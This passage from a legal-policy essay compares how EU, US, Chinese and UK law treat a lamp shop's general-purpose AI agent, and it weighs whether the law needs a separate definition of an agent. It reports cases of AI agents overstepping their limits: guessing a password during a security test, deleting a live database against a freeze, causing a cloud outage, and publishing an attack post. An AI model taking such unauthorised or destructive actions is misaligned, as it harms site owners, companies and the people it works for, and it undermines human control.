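| Customers, China | Generative AI service | The provider must label generated content. Unsettled whether that is the US company or the shop | September 2025 |
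| Customers, UK | None | The shop answers for the agent as it would for an employee | April 2025 (direct fines) |
| Ordering, EU | AI system | No AI Act duty if software takes the order. The shop is bound by contract law, and its bank must usually ask the owner to confirm the payment | September 2019 (payment rule) |
| Ordering, US federal | Electronic agent | The shop must honour an order attributable to it. Unsettled for orders nobody intended | October 2000 |
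| Ordering, California | Electronic agent | The same, under state law. Unsettled in the same way | January 2000 |
| Ordering, Colorado | Electronic agent | The same, under state law. Unsettled in the same way | May 2002 |
| Ordering, China | Automated information system | The shop must honour the order | January 2019 |
| Ordering, UK | None | The shop must honour the order under ordinary contract law. Unsettled for orders nobody intended | No single date |
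| Hiring, EU | High-risk AI system; solely automated decision | The US company must test and document the agent, and the shop must supervise it. Privacy law already restricts the shop. Unsettled if the company excludes hiring | December 2027; May 2018 (privacy) |
| Hiring, US federal | None | The shop must not intentionally discriminate by race. The main employment statute doesn't cover it | 1866 |
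| Hiring, California | Automated-decision system | The shop must not use it to discriminate, and must keep its data for four years | October 2025 |
| Hiring, Colorado | Automated decision-making technology | The shop must give notice, explain rejections and offer human review. Enforcement unsettled | January 2027 |
| Hiring, China | Automated decision-making | The shop must assess the impact beforehand and explain decisions on request | November 2021 |
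| Hiring, UK | Solely automated decision | The shop must inform applicants, hear them and offer human intervention | February 2026 |
| Security test, EU | None | The owner must not break into the website, under national criminal law | September 2015 (EU minimum rules) |
| Security test, US federal | None | The owner must not access the website's computers without authorisation. Unsettled if the agent exceeds her request | 1986 |
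| Security test, California | None | The owner must not access them or cause access. Unsettled in the same way | 1987 |
| Security test, Colorado | None | The owner must not access them without authorisation. Unsettled in the same way | 1979 |
| Security test, China | None | The owner must not intrude into another's network | June 2017 |
| Security test, UK | None | The owner must not try to gain unauthorised access. Unsettled if the agent exceeds her request | August 1990 |

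### The Chinese definition that adds no duty

The agent meets China's definition of an intelligent agent in all four tasks, but the table omits the definition because it imposes no binding duty on the shop or the US company. Under the May 2026 Opinions, officials are to prevent the use of agents for "automated attacks" (Geopolitechs' translation), a phrase that fits Friday's security test well. But a prosecutor in Hangzhou would have to rely on the Cybersecurity Law and the criminal code.

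An older Chinese law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, requires the shop to assess the impact on applicants before it uses automated decision-making. If software alone makes a decision that greatly affects a person's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse the decision. A rejected applicant could argue that losing a job opportunity is such an effect, and would not need to show that the software was an agent.

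### An exemption for customer service that may not fit

Colorado's new chatbot law requires operators to tell users that a conversational AI service is AI (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*). The governor signed it on 29 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*).

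An April version of the Colorado General Assembly's bill exempted software "primarily designed" for commerce, including shopping, returns and customer support. A dedicated returns assistant would easily fit that wording. The lamp shop's agent handles returns on Monday, but its maker designed it for any office job, so the exemption may not apply.

The same version covered only systems that primarily simulate human conversation. The maker could argue that its agent doesn't primarily do this, because it also orders stock and ranks applicants. If that argument succeeded, the law wouldn't cover the agent and the maker wouldn't need an exemption. Both arguments depend on the agent's main purpose, which isn't obvious for a general-purpose agent.

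In Turin the duty to disclose falls on the US company, while in Leeds the shop must consider whether customers would act differently if they knew they were dealing with AI. The CMA holds a British business responsible even when another company designed or supplied the agent. Since April 2025 it has been able to order redress and impose fines without going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. So if the agent wrongly tells a customer in Leeds that a faulty lamp can't be returned, the CMA can act against the shop directly.

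### Four hundred lamps on the owner's card

Suppose the agent orders 400 lamps instead of 40 for its owner in Denver. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if it is by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

She gave the agent her card so it could buy lamps, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that the agent is a tool rather than another person. So the bank will probably treat the payment as hers. She would have to persuade the wholesaler to take the lamps back, or bring a claim against the agent's maker.

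The owner in Turin gets better protection from EU payment rules that don't mention AI. Since September 2019, these rules have generally required a bank to check a customer's identity in two ways before it accepts an online card payment. The customer must also be able to see the amount and the recipient. The owner would usually get a message on her phone asking her to approve a payment for 400 lamps. Some payments, such as small ones, are exempt, and she could still approve without looking. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

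### Hiring in a shop with nine employees

The main federal law against employment discrimination applies to employers with at least 15 employees, so it does not cover the shop in Sacramento or Denver. An 1866 law bans racial discrimination in contracts regardless of the employer's size, but a claimant must prove it was intentional. If the agent gives Black applicants lower scores and nobody intended this, the 1866 law is unlikely to help them.

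California's employment law fills much of this gap. It covers employers with at least five employees, and regulations in force since October 2025 apply it to software that makes or assists hiring decisions. The state's new privacy regulations on automated decisions are less likely to apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that these regulations may miss many systems because they cover only certain businesses, mainly large ones and those that trade in personal data.

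Colorado's law on automated decisions has no exemption for small businesses. From January the Denver shop must tell applicants about the agent, which it can do with a prominent notice on its job page. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain in plain language the agent's part in the decision, which would mean 55 explanations in this hiring round. Each rejected applicant could also ask for human review.

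The US company might have no duties to the shop under the same law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's final text, developers must provide documentation only if they marketed, configured or sold the technology for decisions of this kind, or contracted for that use. The slogan "any office job" is enough to include hiring under the European Commission's draft guidelines, but it may be too vague to trigger Colorado's documentation requirement. In that case, the shop would have to explain the agent's decisions without the company's documentation, though the law limits some details of the explanation to what the developer has supplied.

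The maker's terms of use could also ban using the agent for hiring. Colorado excludes some conversational tools whose terms include such a ban, but only if no person intended them for a consequential decision. The owner intended to use the agent for hiring, so the exclusion shouldn't protect her shop.

The state's draft rules of October 2026 go further. They would require the shop to name the sources of the personal data used, such as a particular school, employer or social media company, and they presume that a business knows which sources its vendor used. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls this infeasible for companies with complex supply chains. A small shop might find it easier, because the agent's harness can record every page the agent opened.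 The owner would still need access to that record, which the maker controls.

It is unclear when the Colorado law will be enforced. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after x.AI sued. The October draft kept the January start date. According to Crenshaw, though, the attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", so a lamp shop that sends its explanations late is unlikely to be the first target.

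The Federal Trade Commission warned in a proposed policy statement that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The shop can probably comply with both the FTC and state law, because notices, explanations and human review don't require changing the agent's rankings.

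### A security test that becomes a break-in

In Leeds, the owner may have committed a crime with Friday's task before the agent found a password that worked, even if she saw the task as a sensible check on a supplier. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Asking an agent to try passwords on someone else's website closely fits that wording, and the attempt does not have to succeed to be an offence.

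In the US, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user is the one who accesses a website through an agent, which would count against the lamp shop's owner. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is not a defence in court, and it might not cover a customer who logs in with a guessed password.

The result is much less certain if the owner only wrote "check whether our wholesaler's site is safe" and expected the agent to read public pages. Hacking offences generally require a person to have intended the access or known that it was unauthorised. The owner didn't intend a break-in, the maker didn't know about it, and the agent cannot be prosecuted, so there might be no crime.

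It could still sue for its losses. In California, AB 316 would stop the defendant in that lawsuit from arguing as a defence that the AI acted autonomously, but it would not help a prosecutor prove intent.

### If a person approves every action

If the owner now approves each message, order and rejection, and each step of the security test, two of the customer entries in the table change. In Turin, the maker's duty to disclose AI no longer applies to replies that the owner properly reviews and sends as the main correspondent. California's bot law probably stops applying too, because it covers accounts whose actions are all or nearly all automated. The result in Leeds stays the same, because the shop is responsible for the replies whether or not the owner approves them.

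In the three US cells for ordering, the software is arguably no longer an "electronic agent", but the shop must still pay for the lamps. If the order was wrong, the shop is in a worse position because the owner approved the 400 lamps herself.

The hiring cells change only if she really considers all 60 applicants. The EU's privacy restriction on solely automated decisions, the UK's duties for such decisions and the right in China to refuse them would then no longer apply. The AI Act's high-risk classification, China's impact assessment and California's employment regulations would still apply.

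Colorado's duties probably remain too. Under the draft rules, the state would presume that the agent materially influenced a decision if the owner reviewed its output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this treats agreement as proof of influence and removes a reason to review applications carefully. The objection has some merit, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate ranking. But the shop could rebut the presumption by showing that the owner independently reviewed substantial information. If it couldn't show this, it would owe applicants an explanation and a review, which is a modest burden.

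Approving the agent's actions makes the security test legally riskier for her. If the agent asks "Shall I try these passwords?" and she clicks "yes", the prosecutor has evidence of her intent, which was previously in doubt.

### If the agent keeps no memory

Deleting the agent's memory after each task changes no duty in the table, even if it takes the agent outside China's definition.

The shop must also keep some of the information that the agent doesn't retain. California's employment regulations require it to keep data from the hiring software for four years, and Colorado requires compliance records for three. From December 2027, the AI Act will require businesses that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The agent can still start every task afresh if its harness stores these records elsewhere. If the harness deletes them, the owner may be unable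 to show why the agent rejected an applicant.

### If two vendors' agents share the work

If the San Francisco agent reads the applications and a second agent, from a company in Toronto, ranks them, only the hiring cells for the EU and Colorado clearly change. The same shop or owner is still behind the customer, ordering and security tasks, however the agents divide the steps.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the two hiring agents count as one high-risk system. If the shop connected them, it is unclear who that system's provider is. Forkast's *Agent Compliance*, a guide for companies, points out that a business that builds software to direct other AI systems may be the deployer of each system and the provider of the combined one. If connecting two subscriptions is enough to make a business a provider, the lamp shop could take on a provider's duties without writing any code.

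In Colorado, the San Francisco company would have no developer duties if it did not know that the shop had built the agent into a hiring system. The shop would still owe applicants an explanation. If an applicant sued for discrimination under state law, the court would divide the fault among the shop and any responsible developers. The shop generally couldn't use a contract to make a developer pay for the shop's own discrimination, because Colorado voids such clauses.

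### If the owner builds the agent herself

The owner might instead download an open-source model and a free harness and build the agent herself. The Turin shop would then be the provider of a system it puts into service for its own use. If the agent deals with customers, the shop would take over the US company's duty to make it disclose that it is AI. If the agent is used for hiring, the shop would take over the duties to test and document it. The open-source exclusion doesn't remove either set of duties. If the shop starts using the agent before December 2027, it can avoid the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the agent's design.

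Colorado treats the same decision more leniently. A business that develops hiring technology for internal use, and doesn't make it available to others, is not a developer there. The Denver shop would still have duties to applicants, but building the agent would not add any.

In Hangzhou, the shop would more clearly be the provider of the generative service that answers its customers, so the labelling duty would probably fall on the shop. The other duties in the table would stay with the same people. However, the owner might face a greater risk in practice on Friday. A commercial agent might have refused to guess the wholesaler's password, while one she built herself would have only the model's own safeguards and any she added.

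## Does the law need a separate definition of an agent?

None of the lamp shop's binding duties depended on a modern definition of an AI agent, so a legislature might conclude that it doesn't need one. But the same laws require very little from the provider of a coding agent that can delete a company's database, and some researchers think agents need their own rules.

The case against a separate definition has three premises:

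1. Existing definitions already cover agents.
2. The duties that come with those definitions fit the risks agents pose.
3. A special definition would soon be out of date, or companies would evade it.

The law does not need a separate definition of an agent if existing law already covers agents and its duties suit them. Even where those duties suit agents badly, a new definition would achieve little if companies could easily evade it.

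### How far the existing definitions go

The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions sufficient to cover agents. Nannini and colleagues add that the legislators deliberately left out a definition of "agent". The Act regulates AI systems whatever their internal design, so legislators don't have to amend it each time engineers find a new way to build one. EU law does already cover agents that run on a language model.

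However, a system can meet the AI Act's definition and still be subject to almost no requirements. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, which presents a report by the think tank The Future Society, Staes-Polet (2025) said that the Act's rules for models and its rules for high-risk systems can both apply to an agent, but that whether agents count as high-risk is an open question. The Replit agent that deleted a live database was an AI system under the Act's definition, but probably not a high-risk one.

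### Whether the duties fit

Nannini and colleagues give the best defence of the existing duties. Most agents share a basic design, a language model that calls tools, but they differ in the field they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. An agent that screens CVs must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. That difference seems right, and a definition of "agent" would blur it by putting both in one category. Nannini and colleagues also count at least eight other EU laws that may apply, including the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected products.

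Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) of The Future Society reply in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act's duties fit agents badly even when they apply. They argue that its accuracy requirement presupposes a right answer. An image classifier can be checked on whether it recognises a tumour, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so its decisions can't simply be marked correct or incorrect.

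Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how an agent can fail even when it is competent at its individual tasks. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. It might still have scored well on a test of its ability to place orders.

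The Act's oversight rules have a similar weakness. They require that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but Gardhouse and Oueslati object that some actions leave no safe state to return to. Suppose the lamp shop's agent orders 40 lamps from one wholesaler, then finds a better price and orders 40 from another, planning to cancel the first order. If the owner presses "stop" before the agent cancels, she gets 80 lamps instead of 40.

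Other critics think the whole approach is wrong for agents. Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) write in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, a brief for the European policy committee of the computing society ACM, that the Act "only partially addresses" the risks. They want to replace static rules for products with oversight that continues while an agent runs. Faroldi (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that the Act depends on a defined purpose, a limited range of foreseeable misuses and harms that someone can estimate in advance, and that agents have none of these. Nannini and colleagues concede part of this, writing that there is no validated method for judging whether human oversight is adequate when one agent delegates work to others.

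The claim that the duties fit is therefore the weakest of the three premises, but its failure doesn't show that the law needs a new definition. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for technical standards that address agents and for guidance from the Commission's AI Office, and neither would require a change to Article 3. The ACM committee does want to amend the Act. According to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), the committee defines agentic AI as systems that can make or revise plans and carry out tasks "with minimal or no human oversight". If the Act used those words, a vendor could add an approval button and argue that its product had more than minimal oversight and so fell outside the definition.

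### How quickly a definition would fail

Past attempts support the prediction that a special definition would become outdated. California's SB 1106 needed a rewrite within three weeks. Nannini and colleagues report that ISO and IEC are revising their 2022 standard that defines an AI agent, so a law that copied its wording might soon be out of date.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined eleven laws, guidelines and other texts and concluded that definitions of an agent cover systems with no special risk while missing the engineering choices that make an agent dangerous. They criticise the EU's data protection supervisor, for example, for reserving "agentic AI" for software that coordinates several agents. A law with that threshold would not cover a single model that plans and acts through tools.

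They also propose their own definition, based on the documentation of six AI companies. It describes a system that pursues goals through multi-step actions while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". The Replit agent deleted the database during a freeze on changes, against its instructions, so the definition, read literally, would exclude it just when it became dangerous. The phrase probably describes how developers want agents to behave, which is harmless in a company's documentation but would be a serious flaw in a statute.

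The best reply is that existing terms also become outdated and can be evaded or hard to apply. A provider can leave the high-risk class by removing a use from its sales material, and the appliedAI study could not classify 40% of its systems. A legislature can also let a regulator update a definition, as the EU did with the computing threshold for models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that a definition lasts longer if it describes what a system does rather than how it works. The difficulty of drafting a definition is therefore a reason for care, especially if large fines would depend on the wording, but it doesn't rule one out.

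Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, advises policymakers to wait and gather evidence first, for instance through sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. This is good advice for expensive rules on how to build agents, but it is less convincing for a duty to keep records of what agents do, because without such records there will be little evidence to gather.

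### The case for a definition

Supporters of a separate definition can also start from three premises:

1. Agents act as well as advise, and this creates risks that advice does not.
2. Duties such as identification, action logs and a means of stopping need something to attach to.
3. China has shown that a government can define agents.

The difference between acting and advising matters because when a system acts, people lose a chance to catch its mistakes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot often does harm only when a person follows its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. If Kiro had only suggested the command, an engineer would have had to run it and might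 have noticed the problem.

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt goes further, arguing that an agent whose actions have real consequences will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever its legal classification. He calls such agents "de facto *subjects* of law". *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, from CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, bases its case for separate treatment on four properties close to those in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles: autonomy, real-world effect, goal complexity and generality.

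But agents aren't the only software that acts. Nugteren, in a brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, describes a crash in which trading algorithms briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although none of them malfunctioned. Simple trading programs can take part in such a crash without planning, memory or a language model. Conversely, an advanced agent can do little damage if its operator gives it no tools. The premise is true, but it separates software that can change something from software that can't, and that difference depends on permissions at least as much as on what is inside the agent.

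The argument about duties is more practical. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that outsiders can use to look up information about it. Someone harmed by an agent could then find out whom to contact to shut it down. Scott Shambaugh had no way to do this when an agent published a post attacking him.

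An identifier is most useful if it leads to somebody who can pay damages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises two approaches from the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human, and the other makes the agent a legal person with assets that a court can use to pay damages. Legal personhood would make the definition far more important, because a court would have to decide whether an agent built from three AI models was one person or three. The definition can be vaguer if each agent is tied to a human, since the same human is responsible however the agents are counted.

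*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a study based on a single platform for agents, recommends that every agent on a hosting platform have a log that nobody can alter and a way to refer problems to a human. The AI Act already requires logs and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems.

The second premise is right that all these duties must apply to something, but that thing doesn't have to be an "agent". The operator of a website that receives an order, for example, wants to know whether software sent it and on whose behalf, but doesn't need to know whether the software plans or remembers.

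China's definition offers little evidence on whether the law needs a separate definition of an agent. It shows that three ministries and agencies could agree on a wording, but it imposes no binding duties, so companies have had no reason to dispute it or to redesign a product to fall outside it.

### What developers disclose without a duty

If developers already identified their agents, kept logs and provided stop controls, a legal duty to do so would add little. The AI Agent Index is the best evidence on whether they do. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The latest edition, by Staufer and colleagues, describes 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

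To choose them, the researchers needed a working test of what an agent is. A product had to pass four requirements, which they based partly on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's work:

- It works mostly on its own, although it may still ask the user about critical decisions.
- It can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a broad goal.
- It can change things on a computer and choose which tools to use.
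- It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The product also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. Of 95 candidates, 30 met the criteria.

| Subject | What the researchers found among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 had no documented practice of doing so by default |
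| Identifying themselves to websites | 7 published stable identifiers and network addresses; 6 presented themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser |
| Records for the user | 10 showed detailed traces of their actions; 12 offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a limit |
| Stopping | 20 documented a way to pause or stop; 4 that run autonomously did not |
| Safety testing | 25 disclosed no internal safety results; 23 had no information on testing by third parties |

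Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, so a website could check each signature against a key published by OpenAI. A signature is much better evidence of who sent a request than a browser's name, which any program can copy.

The figures measure what companies disclosed. The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but did not test the products, so an agent with no documented stop button may still have one. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments. The EU's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI began in August 2026, so some developers may have changed their practice since. Even so, competition alone seems unlikely to make agents identify themselves, because some products benefit from looking like human visitors. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient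 and that structured requirements may be necessary.

Their four requirements also show that a definition can be fairly precise. An inspector could give a product a broad task and count its tool calls. But if the law used that count as a test, a vendor could easily evade it by making its agent pause for a click after every second call. The filters that suit a survey would also work badly in a statute, because they exclude the shop's returns agent, most agents that only write code and everything that AI companies use internally, including the setup that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

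### Attaching the duties to permissions

Osmond and Jego argue that the law should look at the parts that control an agent: its standing instructions, its permissions, the closed environment it runs in and the code that connects it to tools. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, similarly want oversight to move to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their tools. Permissions are probably the easiest of these to write into a statute. Nannini and colleagues give an example from the draft European cybersecurity standard, in which an email agent needs read permission but not send or delete permission.

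Suppose a legislature required an identifier, an action log and a stop control for any AI system that can do at least one of the following:

- spend or transfer more than €1,000 a day;
- delete or alter records that other people rely on;
- log in to an account with someone's credentials;
- run code on a computer connected to the internet.

This rule uses the existing term "AI system" and does not mention goals, planning, memory or autonomy. It covers the Replit agent because of the database. It also covers the returns agent, even with a limit of £50 per refund, because 300 refunds a day would total £15,000. The assistant that asks before each step of a trip to Porto is covered too, because the rule ignores consent, so a vendor can't avoid it by adding a consent button. The rule does not cover a learning thermostat. It does cover the software that reads invoices and pays them in a fixed order,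 although few engineers would call that software an agent. Covering it is sensible, because a misread invoice can cost a company as much as a bad decision.

The duties are fairly simple to divide. The maker of the harness would have to build the log and the stop control, since most customers can't add them. The operator who grants a permission would have to keep both switched on. A regulator would not have to rely only on what the operator reports, because other companies also have records of permissions. A bank knows which cards it has issued, and a cloud provider knows which programs can delete a database. These records are less useful when an agent uses its owner's browser and password, because the bank then can't tell the agent from its owner.

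The rule has weaknesses. An agent can gain access that nobody gave it, as when the lamp shop's agent guessed a password. The permission to run code online matters most because an agent can use it to obtain other permissions. But that permission alone brings most coding agents under the rule, including many that students run on their laptops. This would be acceptable if the duties were light, such as keeping a log, but not if they included a full safety assessment.

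A vendor could also split the permissions among several agents. Three agents that can each spend €400 a day stay below the limit, but together they can spend €1,200. To prevent this, the legislature would have to add up the permissions of agents that work for the same operator, as the Commission's draft guidelines already do with linked agents in hiring.

Other harms require none of the permissions on the list. An agent that can only chat may persuade an employee to transfer money to a fraudster. The false tip to the Philadelphia police required only a web form, with no login or code. Adding "send information to strangers" to the list would cover that case, but also nearly every agent with a browser. The list could also become outdated, an objection the Center for AI and Digital Policy made to the mention of purchases and logins in SB 1106. A list of effects, such as money spent and records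 lost, should last longer than a list of techniques, but a regulator would still need the power to amend it.

### Six triggers compared

AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) that laws shouldn't use the term "artificial intelligence" to set their scope. He recommended that legislators decide which risks they want to reduce and then name the main sources of those risks, which might be a technical method, an application or a capability. The same advice works for "agent". It also means that a single test for when the law applies is unlikely to suit every duty.

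The table compares six triggers. "From outside" means without relying on the company's own account of its product. A small design change counts as an escape only if the danger stays about the same.

| Trigger | Can a regulator check it from outside? | Can a small design change escape it? | Does it reach the agents that can do most harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad system definition, as in the AI Act | Usually | Rarely | Yes, along with spam filters |
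| List of capabilities, as in China and SB 1106 | Partly, by testing the product | Yes, by weakening one listed ability | Most of them |
| Level of autonomy | Rarely | Yes, by adding an approval step | Not reliably |
| Use, as in the AI Act's high-risk list | Often, from sales material | Often, by changing that material | Only in the listed fields |
| Permissions held | Partly, from banks, platforms and cloud companies | With more difficulty | Most, but not those that gain access by themselves |
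| Size of the developer | Yes, from company accounts | Rarely | Only where a large company is responsible |

The broad definition does well in the first two columns, but it doesn't distinguish a dangerous agent from a spam filter. A legislature therefore needs to add a second condition before it imposes any serious duty.

Autonomy is the worst candidate for that condition, even though it comes closest to what people mean by an agent. One product can have several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface ranged from answering questions to acting on websites by itself. Agents built with HubSpot's Breeze software needed close human direction during design but could run with no human involvement once deployed. Osmond and Jego reject levels and argue that software becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again,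 instead of producing a single answer. An engineer could find such a loop in the code, which makes it easier to prove than a level. But a chatbot that searches the web twice before answering also runs a loop, so this test would cover a great deal of harmless software. New York's experience with Local Law 144 also suggests that a condition based on autonomy would be hard to enforce, because the city could hardly tell which employers gave their software enough weight to be covered.

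Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles avoid the problem of a single scale and are useful for deciding which agents to examine first. A statute that relied on them would need a threshold for each of the four properties, and companies could dispute every grade.

A use trigger remains the best choice for harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in hiring, because the law is meant to protect the applicant whether the employer uses an agent or a simple scoring program. A use trigger fails for a general-purpose agent whose user picks the task, and for damage such as a deleted database, which can happen in any field.

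Basing legal duties on the developer's size would work well for requiring tests of the model. Nearly all the agents in the Index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so duties on three companies would reach the models behind most of the popular products, and those companies can afford to test for dangerous abilities. Such duties would do little about careless operators, however, because the developer doesn't control what its customers connect to the model, and a hobbyist can run an open-source model at home without a large company's help.

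Software's permissions are the best trigger for duties to provide identifiers, logs and stop controls, because these duties matter when software can change something that belongs to someone else. A company can avoid the trigger by removing the permission, but that also removes much of the danger. Permissions have had little testing as a general legal trigger. The closest EU example is payment law, which usually requires a bank to ask the customer to confirm an online payment, whether a person or an agent fills in the form.

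For enforceable duties, then, a law can achieve most of what supporters want from a definition of "agent" by combining "AI system" with a permission, a use or the size of the developer. A separate definition is still useful where mistakes do little harm. A government that wants an inventory of its own agents, or a survey of how many companies use them, has to tell people what to count. If the definition mistakenly includes a few thermostats, an official can remove them from the inventory.
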